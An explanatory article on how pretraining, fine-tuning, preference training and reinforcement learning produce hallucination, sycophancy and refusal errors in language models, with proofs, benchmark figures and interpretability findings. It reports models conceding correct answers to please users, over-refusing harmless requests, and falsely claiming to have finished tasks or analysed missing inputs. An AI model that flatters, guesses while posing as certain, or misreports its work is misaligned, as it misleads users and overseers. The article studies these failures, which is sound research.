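# How training causes hallucination, sycophancy and refusal errors in language models

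## The four errors and the stages of training

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks instead of just continuing a text. This mostly works, but the resulting assistants make four recurring errors: they state falsehoods in the same tone as truths (hallucination), agree with users who are mistaken (sycophancy), refuse harmless requests (over-refusal) and occasionally grant harmful ones (under-refusal).

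Much of the research on these errors starts from the suspicion that training itself produces them, rather than just failing to remove them. A procedure that rewards answering will also reward some guesses, and a procedure that rewards refusing dangerous requests may also reward refusing harmless requests that look dangerous.

### Telling the errors apart

A *hallucination* is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a model asked for the birthday of a little-known botanist may answer "14 March 1871" although no text in its training data gives that date. This differs from a lie because a liar knows the truth and says something else to deceive, whereas the model typically never learned the botanist's birthday. It also differs from an error copied from the training data. If thousands of web pages credit Einstein with a remark he never made, a model that repeats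 the attribution has reproduced its training data accurately, and the remedy is better data. A reader who sees only the answer cannot tell these cases apart, which is one reason researchers look inside the model.

*Sycophancy* means endorsing or flattering a user's view, work or person beyond what the facts warrant. For example, a user submits a business plan whose costs exceed its income in every year, and the model calls it brilliant. A model can be polite without being sycophantic, as in "this is a clear draft, and the central calculation is wrong". It can also change its mind without being sycophantic, and should do so if a user points out a slip in a proof. A useful test is to reply "I think that's wrong", without giving a reason, to both correct and incorrect answers. A model that abandons both equally often is responding to the pushback and not to any reason.

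A model can also agree with a false claim because it doesn't know the claim is false. But in *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, Huang (2026) examined models that write out their reasoning before they reply, and found that the reasoning often kept the correct position while the reply conceded the point. Huang concludes that the model chooses to please the user. The traces support at least the narrower conclusion that, in those cases, the model had the right answer available but replied differently.

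*Over-refusal* is declining a harmless request, as when a programmer asks how to kill a frozen process and the model replies that it cannot help with killing. *Under-refusal* is complying with a request that the model should decline under its rules, as when a user asks for software that secretly reads a partner's messages, calls it a class exercise, and gets it. Whether a response counts as either error depends on the developer's rules. These differ between companies, so refusal rates measured against different companies' policies are hard to compare.

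*Abstention*, which is declining to answer for lack of knowledge, is different from refusing for safety, although the wording can be identical ("I can't answer that"). Adding the missing fact to the conversation should turn an abstention into an answer but should not change a safety refusal. If a count combines all non-answers, a model that abstains more will look more prone to refuse.

### What each stage of training rewards

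A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training adjusts them in stages, and each stage favours different behaviour.

*Pretraining* comes first and uses most of the data. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that follows. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of "to be or not to …". If the model confidently predicts "the", the loss is high, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make "be" more likely. The usual loss for a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If p was 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and if p was 0.01 it is about 4.6. This formula favours whatever the text contains, whether or not it is true, and there is a statistical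 argument that a model trained this way will guess wrongly about some rare facts even when its data contain no errors. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but, as CSET notes, struggles to refuse harmful requests.

Everything after that is post-training. In *fine-tuning on example answers*, the developer collects conversations in which an assistant replies well and trains the model on them with the same next-token loss. This stage favours answers that resemble the examples. The model learns from them how long to make an answer, how sure to sound and which requests to refuse, and it has to extend these patterns to requests that the examples never covered.

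In *preference training*, the assistant learns from people's judgments of answers rather than by imitating examples. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score. In the common formulation, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so if A scores one point higher, people prefer it about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers that score well. Many models learned to refuse requests for hate speech through this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). But RLHF rewards answers that people approve of, and their approval depends on whether an answer is true only as far as they can check it. CSET reports that post-training changes to ChatGPT in April 2025 made it more sycophantic,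 and that OpenAI had to withdraw the update. The effects of different training stages can also compound. According to CSET, two post-training processes together left GPT models with an odd fixation on goblins a year later.

The newest large component is *reinforcement learning with checkable rewards*. The model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task many times, and a program checks whether the answer matches the key or the code passes its tests. Training then makes the passing attempts more likely. This reward doesn't depend on human taste, but the check covers only what someone thought to check. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, the model loses no reward by guessing. For tasks that a program can't check cleanly, developers often have another model grade the work against written criteria, so the reward is that model's approval.

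### Looking inside, and what counts as evidence

To connect an error with a stage of training, researchers try to find the internal mechanism that produces the error. Four terms recur in this work. A *neuron* is a small unit in the network that computes one number from its inputs. The numbers across a layer form a long list, h, which describes the model's internal activity at that moment. This list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a *direction* is a line in that space along which some property varies, such as how dangerous a request appears. A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually little more than a weighted sum of the numbers in h, that estimates such a property from h. An *activation intervention* changes the activity while the model runs to test whether behaviour changes with it. For example, researchers might replace h with h + αv, where v is a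 direction and α sets the size of the change.

A mechanism is *upstream* of an error if it acts earlier in the chain of causes and the error depends on it. A filter that deletes false sentences from finished answers removes the error but not the upstream mechanism. A mechanism is *learned* if training put it there. This has to be shown, because some of the behaviour users see has other causes. CSET recounts that when DeepSeek released its model R1, users found that it would not criticise China's ruling party, but the refusals disappeared when people downloaded the weights and ran them on their own machines. The refusals had come from software around the model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model. These acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes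 caught harmless requests. A user might well mistake this for over-refusal, but retraining Fable 5 would not change it.

There are three grades of evidence for a learned, upstream mechanism. One suspected mechanism is an internal danger signal that reacts to single words such as "kill", causing a model to refuse harmless requests.

The weakest grade of evidence is *prediction*, where a probe shows that the signal is high on exactly the harmless requests that the model refuses. This would be a reason to look further but not much more, since the signal may accompany the refusal without causing it. Huang's reasoning traces are also evidence of this kind, because they show what was present when the model conceded but not what made it concede.

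*Intervention* provides stronger evidence. If researchers lower the danger signal while the model runs and it then answers the programmer's question, this suggests that the signal helps cause the refusal. But a strong enough push to a network's activations in almost any direction will disrupt it, so a convincing experiment also tries random directions of equal strength and checks that unrelated abilities survive. Intervening on a finished model can show how the error arises in that model, but not how the mechanism originated.

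The best evidence for a claim about training comes from changing the training itself. Researchers train two copies of a model on data that differ in one respect, then compare their behavior. For example, they might compare refusals when only one copy has also seen harmless uses of "kill" with full answers. If the refusals differ, the data caused the difference. Because training runs are expensive and companies seldom publish their data, most such experiments use small models. They show that a certain kind of training can cause the error, but not that it did so in a particular commercial system. A training experiment alone also doesn't explain how the error arises inside the model, so the most persuasive cases combine it with an intervention.

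### How common the errors are now

Published error rates go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, reran 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They kept each original set-up and fitted a trend over release dates to estimate how much of each effect remained at the end of September 2026. They classed a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 (44%) had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger. Gubailovsky (2026), reporting the study for the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, writes that the weaknesses that disappeared did so about 16 months after publication on average, and that around 60% of the effects were still visible two years after they were first described.

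The clearest improvement is in invented references. In 2023, two researchers asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented references, though some other models still do. Turner (2026), in a commentary also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets their data as showing that the best current models invent few or no references. Other hallucinations, such as false statements about niche subjects and invented names of software packages, have become less common but persist. Publicity may partly explain the difference, since developers can train against a well-known failure.

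A newer model can answer more questions correctly than its predecessor and still hallucinate more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability report published with the model in July, records higher overall accuracy than for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but slightly more factual hallucinations. Both can increase when a model abstains less. Suppose one model answers 70 questions out of 100 and gets 60 right, while its successor answers 85 and gets 72 right. Correct answers rise from 60 to 72, and false ones from 10 to 13. The summary figures do not show whether Opus 5 follows this pattern, but Anthropic did find a surprising number of cases in which it confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

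Queen and Zou found that six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception no longer held, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when challenged. The one habit that had strengthened was adjusting praise to match the user's stated preference, so Gubailovsky's headline that models "flatter more and more" (in translation) is too simple. Conversation length also matters, though, and the usual short tests miss its effect. When Huang had a second model play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns, all four commercial systems and all three versions of a small open model gave way more often as the conversation went on. Rates of sycophancy also vary widely between models. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users kept repeating a false statement to seven models, which affirmed it in between 0.08%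 and 12.3% of responses, depending on the model.

Much of the literature lags behind such changes. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), a survey of 1,845 comparative studies, found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the study testing it appeared online. Turner gives the example of an April 2026 paper that compared doctoral students with "generative AI" and took all the AI answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

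The most detailed recent figures on refusals come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, of September 2026. The company tested single requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Some requests were harmful, and others were on sensitive subjects but fine to answer. It ran each model through the API without a system prompt, and again on the claude.ai website, where a system prompt gives the model standing instructions before every conversation. The table restates the results as error rates.

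| Model | Harmful requests: response gave harmful help, API | The same, claude.ai | Harmless requests: refused, API | The same, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The harmful-help columns probably overstate under-refusal in the ordinary sense, because Anthropic grades strictly and many of Fable 5.1's failures were mixed responses. For instance, it declined to name a drug dose but then explained how to make an injection safer. All four models gave less harmful help and refused more harmless requests on claude.ai than through the API, with no change to the weights, so instructions can change which requests a model refuses after training has ended.

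Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what share of requests are harmful. For Fable 5.1, the website setting prevents about 4.9 harmful responses per hundred harmful requests and adds about 0.3 refusals per hundred harmless ones. If harmless requests on sensitive subjects outnumbered harmful ones by a hundred to one, the setting would cause roughly seven needless refusals for each harmful response it prevented. Nobody outside the company can check the true proportion, and the figures come from the company's tests of its own models.

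Models do worse on harmful requests when they act as agents, running tools and writing code. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model underlying Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious cybersecurity requests and assisted with 98.4% of permitted ones. Opus 5 refused fewer malicious requests (83.6%) but helped with more permitted ones (99.7%). Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refused more. The trade-off is not fixed, since Claude Mythos 5 matched Sonnet 5's refusal rate of 90.7% on malicious requests while helping with 99.0% of permitted ones, compared with Sonnet 5's 96.9%. A model can evidently get better at telling malicious requests from permitted ones, as well as become more or less willing to refuse.

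Models give up refusals over long conversations, as they give up correct answers. Anthropic's reviewers noted that the model behind Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and half of the items in Huang's test were unethical requests rather than false claims. The hypothesis that a single tendency to comply underlies several of these errors comes partly from this similarity.

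## Completion pressure: why training favours a guess over "I don't know"

A model that never learned the botanist's birthday could say so, but models often give a date instead. *Completion pressure* is the learned tendency to supply an answer or a finished result whether or not the model has the means to. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the main mathematical account of it. A revision, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April. It kept the mathematics and added experiments on commercial models. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

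Their argument has five steps:

1. Pretraining fits a model to the probabilities of its training text, whether or not the text is true.
2. A model that fits those probabilities well will write errors wherever it cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones.
3. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't recognise the true version unless it met the fact in training.
4. Later training could teach the model to abstain in such cases, but most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.
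5. Developers choose their data, methods and models by benchmark scores, and so end up favouring models that guess.

Steps 1 to 3 rest on a proof and concern only base models. Steps 4 and 5 are about incentives, and there is much less evidence for step 5.

### Why a model that fits its data makes errors

The proof relates writing to the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Let X be a set of plausible texts, made up of valid texts V and errors E, and let |V| and |E| be the number of each. An "I don't know" counts as valid. Training texts come from a probability distribution p, and the proof assumes that they contain no errors. Pretraining produces a model p̂, which also gives each text in X a probability. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E, or the chance that a text written by the model contains an error.

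Now imagine a quiz on validity. Half the items are training texts, and half are errors picked at random from E. The model needs no extra training to take the quiz, because its own probabilities supply the answers: a text x counts as "valid" if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, and otherwise as "error". Kalai and colleagues call this the "Is-It-Valid" problem and write err_iiv for the share of items that the model gets wrong. They prove that for any model,

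err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with dates. The last term, δ (delta), measures a mismatch between the model and its training text. Let A be the set of texts that the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then δ is the gap between the share of training text that falls in A and the share of the model's output that does. If these shares are 70% and 60%, δ is 0.1.

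The bound comes from the two kinds of mistake that the model can make on the quiz. One is accepting an error as valid. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model accepts it only if its probability of writing that error is above 1/|E|. Every mistake of this kind therefore adds more than twice its share of the quiz to err.

The model may also reject valid texts because it gives them low probabilities. Training texts make up half the quiz, so the share of training text outside A is twice the share of quiz items the model gets wrong in this way. The share of the model's output outside A differs from that by at most δ. At most |V|/|E| of the model's output is valid text outside A, since there are only |V| valid texts and each one outside A has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output outside A must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

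The bound is useful only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the model puts too little of its output in A, scaling up the probabilities of everything in A would lower the training loss, so training has not finished. δ equals the slope of the loss with respect to that scaling factor, which is zero at a minimum of the loss. This argument requires only that the model be flexible enough to make that adjustment. But a bad model can also have a small δ. One that gave every text in X the same probability would have δ = 0 and would write mostly errors.

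### Facts that appear only once

The same reasoning applies to answers to questions. The bound replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. If a question asks for a birthday as a day and month, two responses are valid (the true date and "I don't know") and 364 are wrong, so the term is about 0.005.

Suppose a fifth of the birthday questions are about people whose birthdays were absent from the training data, and that the training text always gives a date. The model can do no better than a coin toss on those people, so it gets 10% of the whole quiz wrong even if it is perfect on everyone else. The bound is then 2 × 0.10 − 0.005 − δ. If δ is near zero, the model must give false answers to at least 19% of the questions.

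In practice nobody knows what share of questions will concern facts missing from the data. Kalai and colleagues estimate it with a method that Alan Turing devised. In any large sample, the share of items that have turned up exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If many species in a naturalist's notebook have a single entry, plenty of others are probably still unseen. So the *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. For facts with no pattern, the theorem guarantees with at least 99% probability that

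err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. This is the source of the paper's best-known example: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the data, expect a base model to err on at least 20% of them. That figure holds only for very large samples. With a million training examples the guaranteed minimum is under 8%, and with a hundred million it is about 18%.

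In the theorem, the number of singletons, or facts seen once in training, indicates how many facts are missing from the training data. It does not imply that models get the singletons wrong. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that remembers every answer it saw in training, including those it saw once, and picks a random date for people whose birthdays it never saw. Its error rate almost exactly equals the singleton rate, which shows that nobody could make the bound much stronger. The proof relies on training revealing nothing about a missing birthday. One can therefore imagine drawing the true date after training has ended, so no model could have prepared for it.

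Real facts are rarely this arbitrary. A person's name hints at their nationality and generation, so a model can often guess better than chance. But a model has more chances to make an error when a fact can be written in many ways. Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relation between hallucination, singleton rate and calibration.

Errors also have sources other than rare facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The information was in the question, but the model receives text as tokens such as "SEE", which makes counting letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before it answers, counts correctly. Invented references don't fit the singleton account well either. Most publications appear several times across web pages and other papers,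 so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That explanation is consistent with the fall in invented references that Queen and Zou found, because better models can reduce this kind of error even if the facts appear no more often in the training data.

### Models that always abstain, and models that search

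A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. Suppose the training text gives a date for 90% of birthday questions and says "I don't know" to the other 10%. All of the model's output falls in A, but only 10% of the training text does, so δ is 0.9. The model also rejects every true date in the quiz, so 2·err_iiv is 0.9. The two terms cancel, and the bound allows an error rate of zero.

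The theorem therefore proves that, with limited data, a model cannot both match the statistics of its training text and avoid writing falsehoods. Pretraining teaches the model to match the statistics. Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the data would not remove the conflict, because the base model would learn how often *writers* decline to answer. In the supplement's example, the model abstains about unfamiliar people exactly as often as the training text does, regardless of what it has learned, and guesses the rest of the time.

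The proof does not rule out post-training that teaches a model to abstain when it lacks the fact, though this would increase δ. Under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It uses a calculator and a list of stored answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

Some researchers call hallucination inevitable. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) number all possible models and all possible inputs, then define a "true" answer to each input that differs from the answer of the model with the same number. Every model is then wrong at least once. (They also claim that each model fails infinitely often. Their printed construction guarantees only one failure per model, though a different numbering would fix this.) They disagree with Kalai and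 colleagues because they define hallucination as any output other than the true answer, which includes abstaining. For a user, though, a confident wrong answer is false, while "I can't tell whether this program will ever stop" is only incomplete. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, describes a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues (2024) under which a system that answers every paraphrase of a question consistently must hallucinate infinitely often on some classes of problem, unless it in effect computes when to say "I don't know".

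The general bound on base-model errors still holds for a model that can search the web, but it may no longer require many errors. If search returns the botanist's obituary, the model can easily tell the true date from 364 false ones, so err_iiv is close to zero and the bound allows an error rate close to zero. The singleton theorem no longer applies, since it assumes that the model has no information about the missing fact. The difficulty returns when search finds nothing, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some questions have no available answer, however large the model and however well it searches. On those questions a model must either guess or abstain, and its choice depends on what later training rewarded.

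### How marking rewards a guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. If a model's best answer has probability q of being right, guessing earns q points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores better on average whenever q is above zero. Even random guessing on a four-way multiple-choice question earns 0.25 points on average.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine, SWE-bench, checks whether a model's changes to a program pass a set of tests, so admitting it has no solution scores the same as submitting a broken patch. The exception, WildBench, uses another model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so an honest "I don't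 know" may still score below a partly false answer.

Exam boards have long dealt with guessing by subtracting marks for wrong answers, as some Indian entrance exams do and the American SAT once did. Let the penalty be t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1, and let abstaining earn zero. The average score for answering is then

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70% it loses 0.2, and at 75% it breaks even. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds, and the 2026 version has the correct figure.) Giving 0.75 points for an abstention and none for an error creates the same incentive.

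Both papers propose that questions state the penalty for a wrong answer, as exams do. Otherwise a model has to guess how heavily errors are penalised, and no single model will be best at every penalty. If the question states the penalty, one model can adapt to whatever it is.

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. When the prompt gave no scoring rule, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, got 20.8% wrong and declined the rest, while the older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% right against 20.2%. It could therefore answer some of the questions it had declined, but nearly all its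 extra guesses were wrong, and its error rate rose to 76.7%.

The researchers then tested how the marking rule affects scores for a simple remedy for hallucination. Four commercial models answered each SimpleQA question twice. If the model judged that its two answers agreed, the first one stood, and if they conflicted, the reply became "I don't know". The table shows average scores per question, marked first for accuracy alone and then with one point off for each error. The questions did not mention either marking rule.

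| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | One-point penalty, no check | One-point penalty, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, but one who subtracted a point for each error would adopt it for all four. When the questions included the scoring rule, the check helped at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because the researchers changed the check for that case, so that it picked the better of the two answers and never abstained.

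Stating the rule did not make the models abstain often enough. They generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, which is lower than they would have scored by abstaining on every question.

Penalising wrong answers can favour a model that never answers. Ravikumar applied penalties to published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. With one point off per error, GPT-4o fell from second place to sixth, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which had attempted only a quarter of the questions. A hypothetical model that always abstained beat all eight. Such a model is useless, so Ravikumar recommends publishing scores over a range of penalties, together with each model's abstention rate. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a different limit, that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

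### From marks to weights

Whether this marking causes models to guess depends on how developers use it. If they train a model by reinforcement learning on a benchmark's questions, the marks directly change its weights. If they only use the benchmark to compare models, the marks can influence which model they release and which methods they keep, but don't change any weights. Ravikumar separates these two uses and attributes the damage done by leaderboards mainly to selection. Kalai and colleagues likewise argue that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms.

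Their experiment shows that accuracy would mislead a developer who relied on it, but it doesn't show that developers do rely on it. There is some evidence that they also consider other measures. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored lower on SimpleQA than o4-mini. Ravikumar considers a similar objection, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all improved abstention through post-training while the main benchmarks stayed the same. He conjectures in reply that this training helps mostly where a model already detects its own uncertainty. Selecting models by accuracy probably slows progress on abstention, but nobody has measured by how much.

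The case for a direct effect on the weights is stronger. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, has the model attempt the same problem several times and gives each attempt an advantage of (r − μ)/σ, where r is the attempt's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

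Suppose that in eight attempts the model makes one lucky guess, guesses wrongly four times and says "I don't know" three times. Only the lucky guess earns a point. Its advantage is about +2.6, and each of the other seven attempts gets about −0.4. The advantages sum to about +1.1 for the five guesses and −1.1 for the three abstentions. Repeated over many problems, this trains the model to guess. If no attempt succeeds, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. The pressure to guess therefore comes from questions on which guesses sometimes work. Whether the habit spreads to questions that have no answer has to be tested.

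Several experiments suggest that training a model to reason better makes it less ready to decline unanswerable questions. Song and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues published the same year, draws on 20 datasets for questions a model should decline to answer, for instance because they leave something out, rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. Ravikumar reports its main result, that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in subjects on which the models had trained. The average comes from only two pairs of models, so another pair could easily have given a different figure.

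Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared more pairs in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from six families, using one version trained for reasoning and one trained to follow instructions from each. Some of the questions were school mathematics problems from which other researchers had removed a necessary number. The prompt for the reasoning models warned that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was. Even so, every reasoning model did worse at abstaining than at answering. The instruction-following versions did better at abstaining than at answering overall, mainly because of four of the six pairs.

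People did better than the reasoning models on a sample of the same questions. The 83 participants included in the analysis spotted unanswerable questions well above chance and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The reasoning models tended to write more when a question had no answer. Their written reasoning usually identified the gap within the first quarter, but they kept writing. This counts against the idea that models guess only because they fail to notice the problem, though that question depends on how models register what they know.

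Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the reasoning training caused the difference. Their comparison supports this but doesn't prove it, because the two published versions of a model can differ in their data and in many other ways. Their later experiment is better evidence about the effect of the reward. They trained reasoning models with a reward that discouraged further work after the model had found the gap, and abstention rose by 14.7% on average.

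Yin and colleagues (2026), whose work Ravikumar summarises, tested more directly how far the habit spreads. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. Afterwards, the model was more likely to call tools it did not have. Since the training did not reward tool use, the model seems to have learned a general habit of producing something. But they saw a similar rise when they prompted a model to reason before answering, with no new training, so longer reasoning may contribute to the effect independently of the reward.

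Most of these experiments used small open models. Among large commercial models, abstention varies widely by developer. The website Live in the Future reports figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 86%. This rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 therefore answered about 37 wrongly and abstained on six. Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 36%. These figures are second-hand and both models now have successors, but a gap this large suggests that developers' choices matter more than any mathematical limit.

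### Agents that report finished work

Completion pressure can also appear when an input is missing rather than a fact. For example, a user asks for an analysis of a spreadsheet, the upload fails, and the model describes a sales trend anyway. Theorems about rare facts don't apply here, because detecting that the spreadsheet is missing requires no knowledge of the world.

OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, and gave models only the questions. According to OpenAI's August 2025 announcement, *Introducing GPT-5*, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The company says a reasoning model may learn to lie about finishing a task, or to be overconfident, because this earned reward in training.

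The test doesn't establish this explanation, though it is plausible. If every chart question in training came with a chart, o3 may never have learned that one could be missing. The improvement also doesn't show which change in training was responsible, because the reasoning version of GPT-5, which OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists as o3's successor, differs from o3 in many ways. But since the successor mostly avoided o3's behaviour, the comparison does show that the behaviour was not a fixed property of language models.

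Agents can make the same kind of false report about work they could not do. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) includes an essay by Anthropic's Claude that mentions an outside test of GPT-5.5. In 29% of samples, the model falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task. The figure is second-hand, so it is only weak evidence that models after GPT-5 still make such false reports.

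An agent can also mislead by leaving something out. For example, it might list the four files it processed without mentioning a fifth that it couldn't open. A test for false statements would miss this because everything the agent wrote is true, but the user will probably believe the work is complete. If a plain instruction to report obstacles made such omissions rarer, this would suggest the model had noticed the obstacles and left them out by default.

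## How a model recognises what it knows, and how recognition misfires

To abstain only when it lacks a fact, a model needs an internal signal that separates what it can recall from what it can't. Language models have a signal that partly does this, but it mainly tracks whether a name is familiar. Recalling a particular fact about the person, place or work is a separate step, which can fail even when the name is well known. For example, a model may have seen a famous botanist's name thousands of times in training and still not have learned the botanist's birthday.

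### Finding the signal

Researchers can't simply look for a "known person" neuron, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Many use a *sparse autoencoder* instead, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts. It takes the list of numbers h from one layer and converts it into a much longer list, a, most of whose entries are zero. It then rebuilds h as a sum of fixed directions:

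h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b.

Each d is a direction the autoencoder has learned, each a is the strength of that direction in the current text, and b is a constant. The training loss is the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty for every non-zero entry in a, so the autoencoder has to describe each state with only a few directions. These directions are called *features*, and people can often tell what one responds to. For example, one feature in a Google model responds to reports that the cause of an event is still unknown.

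Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied this method to Gemma 2 2B and 9B, open Google models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the rest. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names. To avoid features that recognised only one type of entity, such as basketball players, they ranked features by their worst score across the four types.

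The best features worked for all four types, and the middle layers separated known from unknown names most clearly. One feature in the 2B model was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-name features also responded more often to titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

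### Steering between invention and abstention

The chat versions of Gemma 2 sometimes abstain when a question contains an unfamiliar name. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name direction to the 2B chat model's activity, it abstained on nearly every question about unknown entities. Removing that direction from the weights made it abstain much less often, and adding the known-name direction reduced abstention slightly. In individual replies, adding the unknown-name direction made the model decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player, while adding the known-name direction made it invent details about "Wilson Brown", a player who does not exist.

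These effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The added directions were also about twice as large as the activity they changed, so the experiment shows that the directions can cause these effects but not how much they contribute normally.

Part of the effect comes through attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Some of these heads copy facts about a named entity to the end of the question, where the answer begins. Adding the unknown-name direction made these heads attend less to the name, and adding the known-name direction made them attend more. Recognition therefore affects whether the model retrieves facts as well as whether it abstains.

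The autoencoders in these experiments were trained on the base model, which had not been taught when to abstain. Recognising a name is presumably useful in pretraining because it helps the model predict whether a specific detail will follow. Since the base model's directions also controlled abstention in the chat model, Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning reused an existing mechanism. If fine-tuning had built a new recogniser, the old directions would probably have had little effect.

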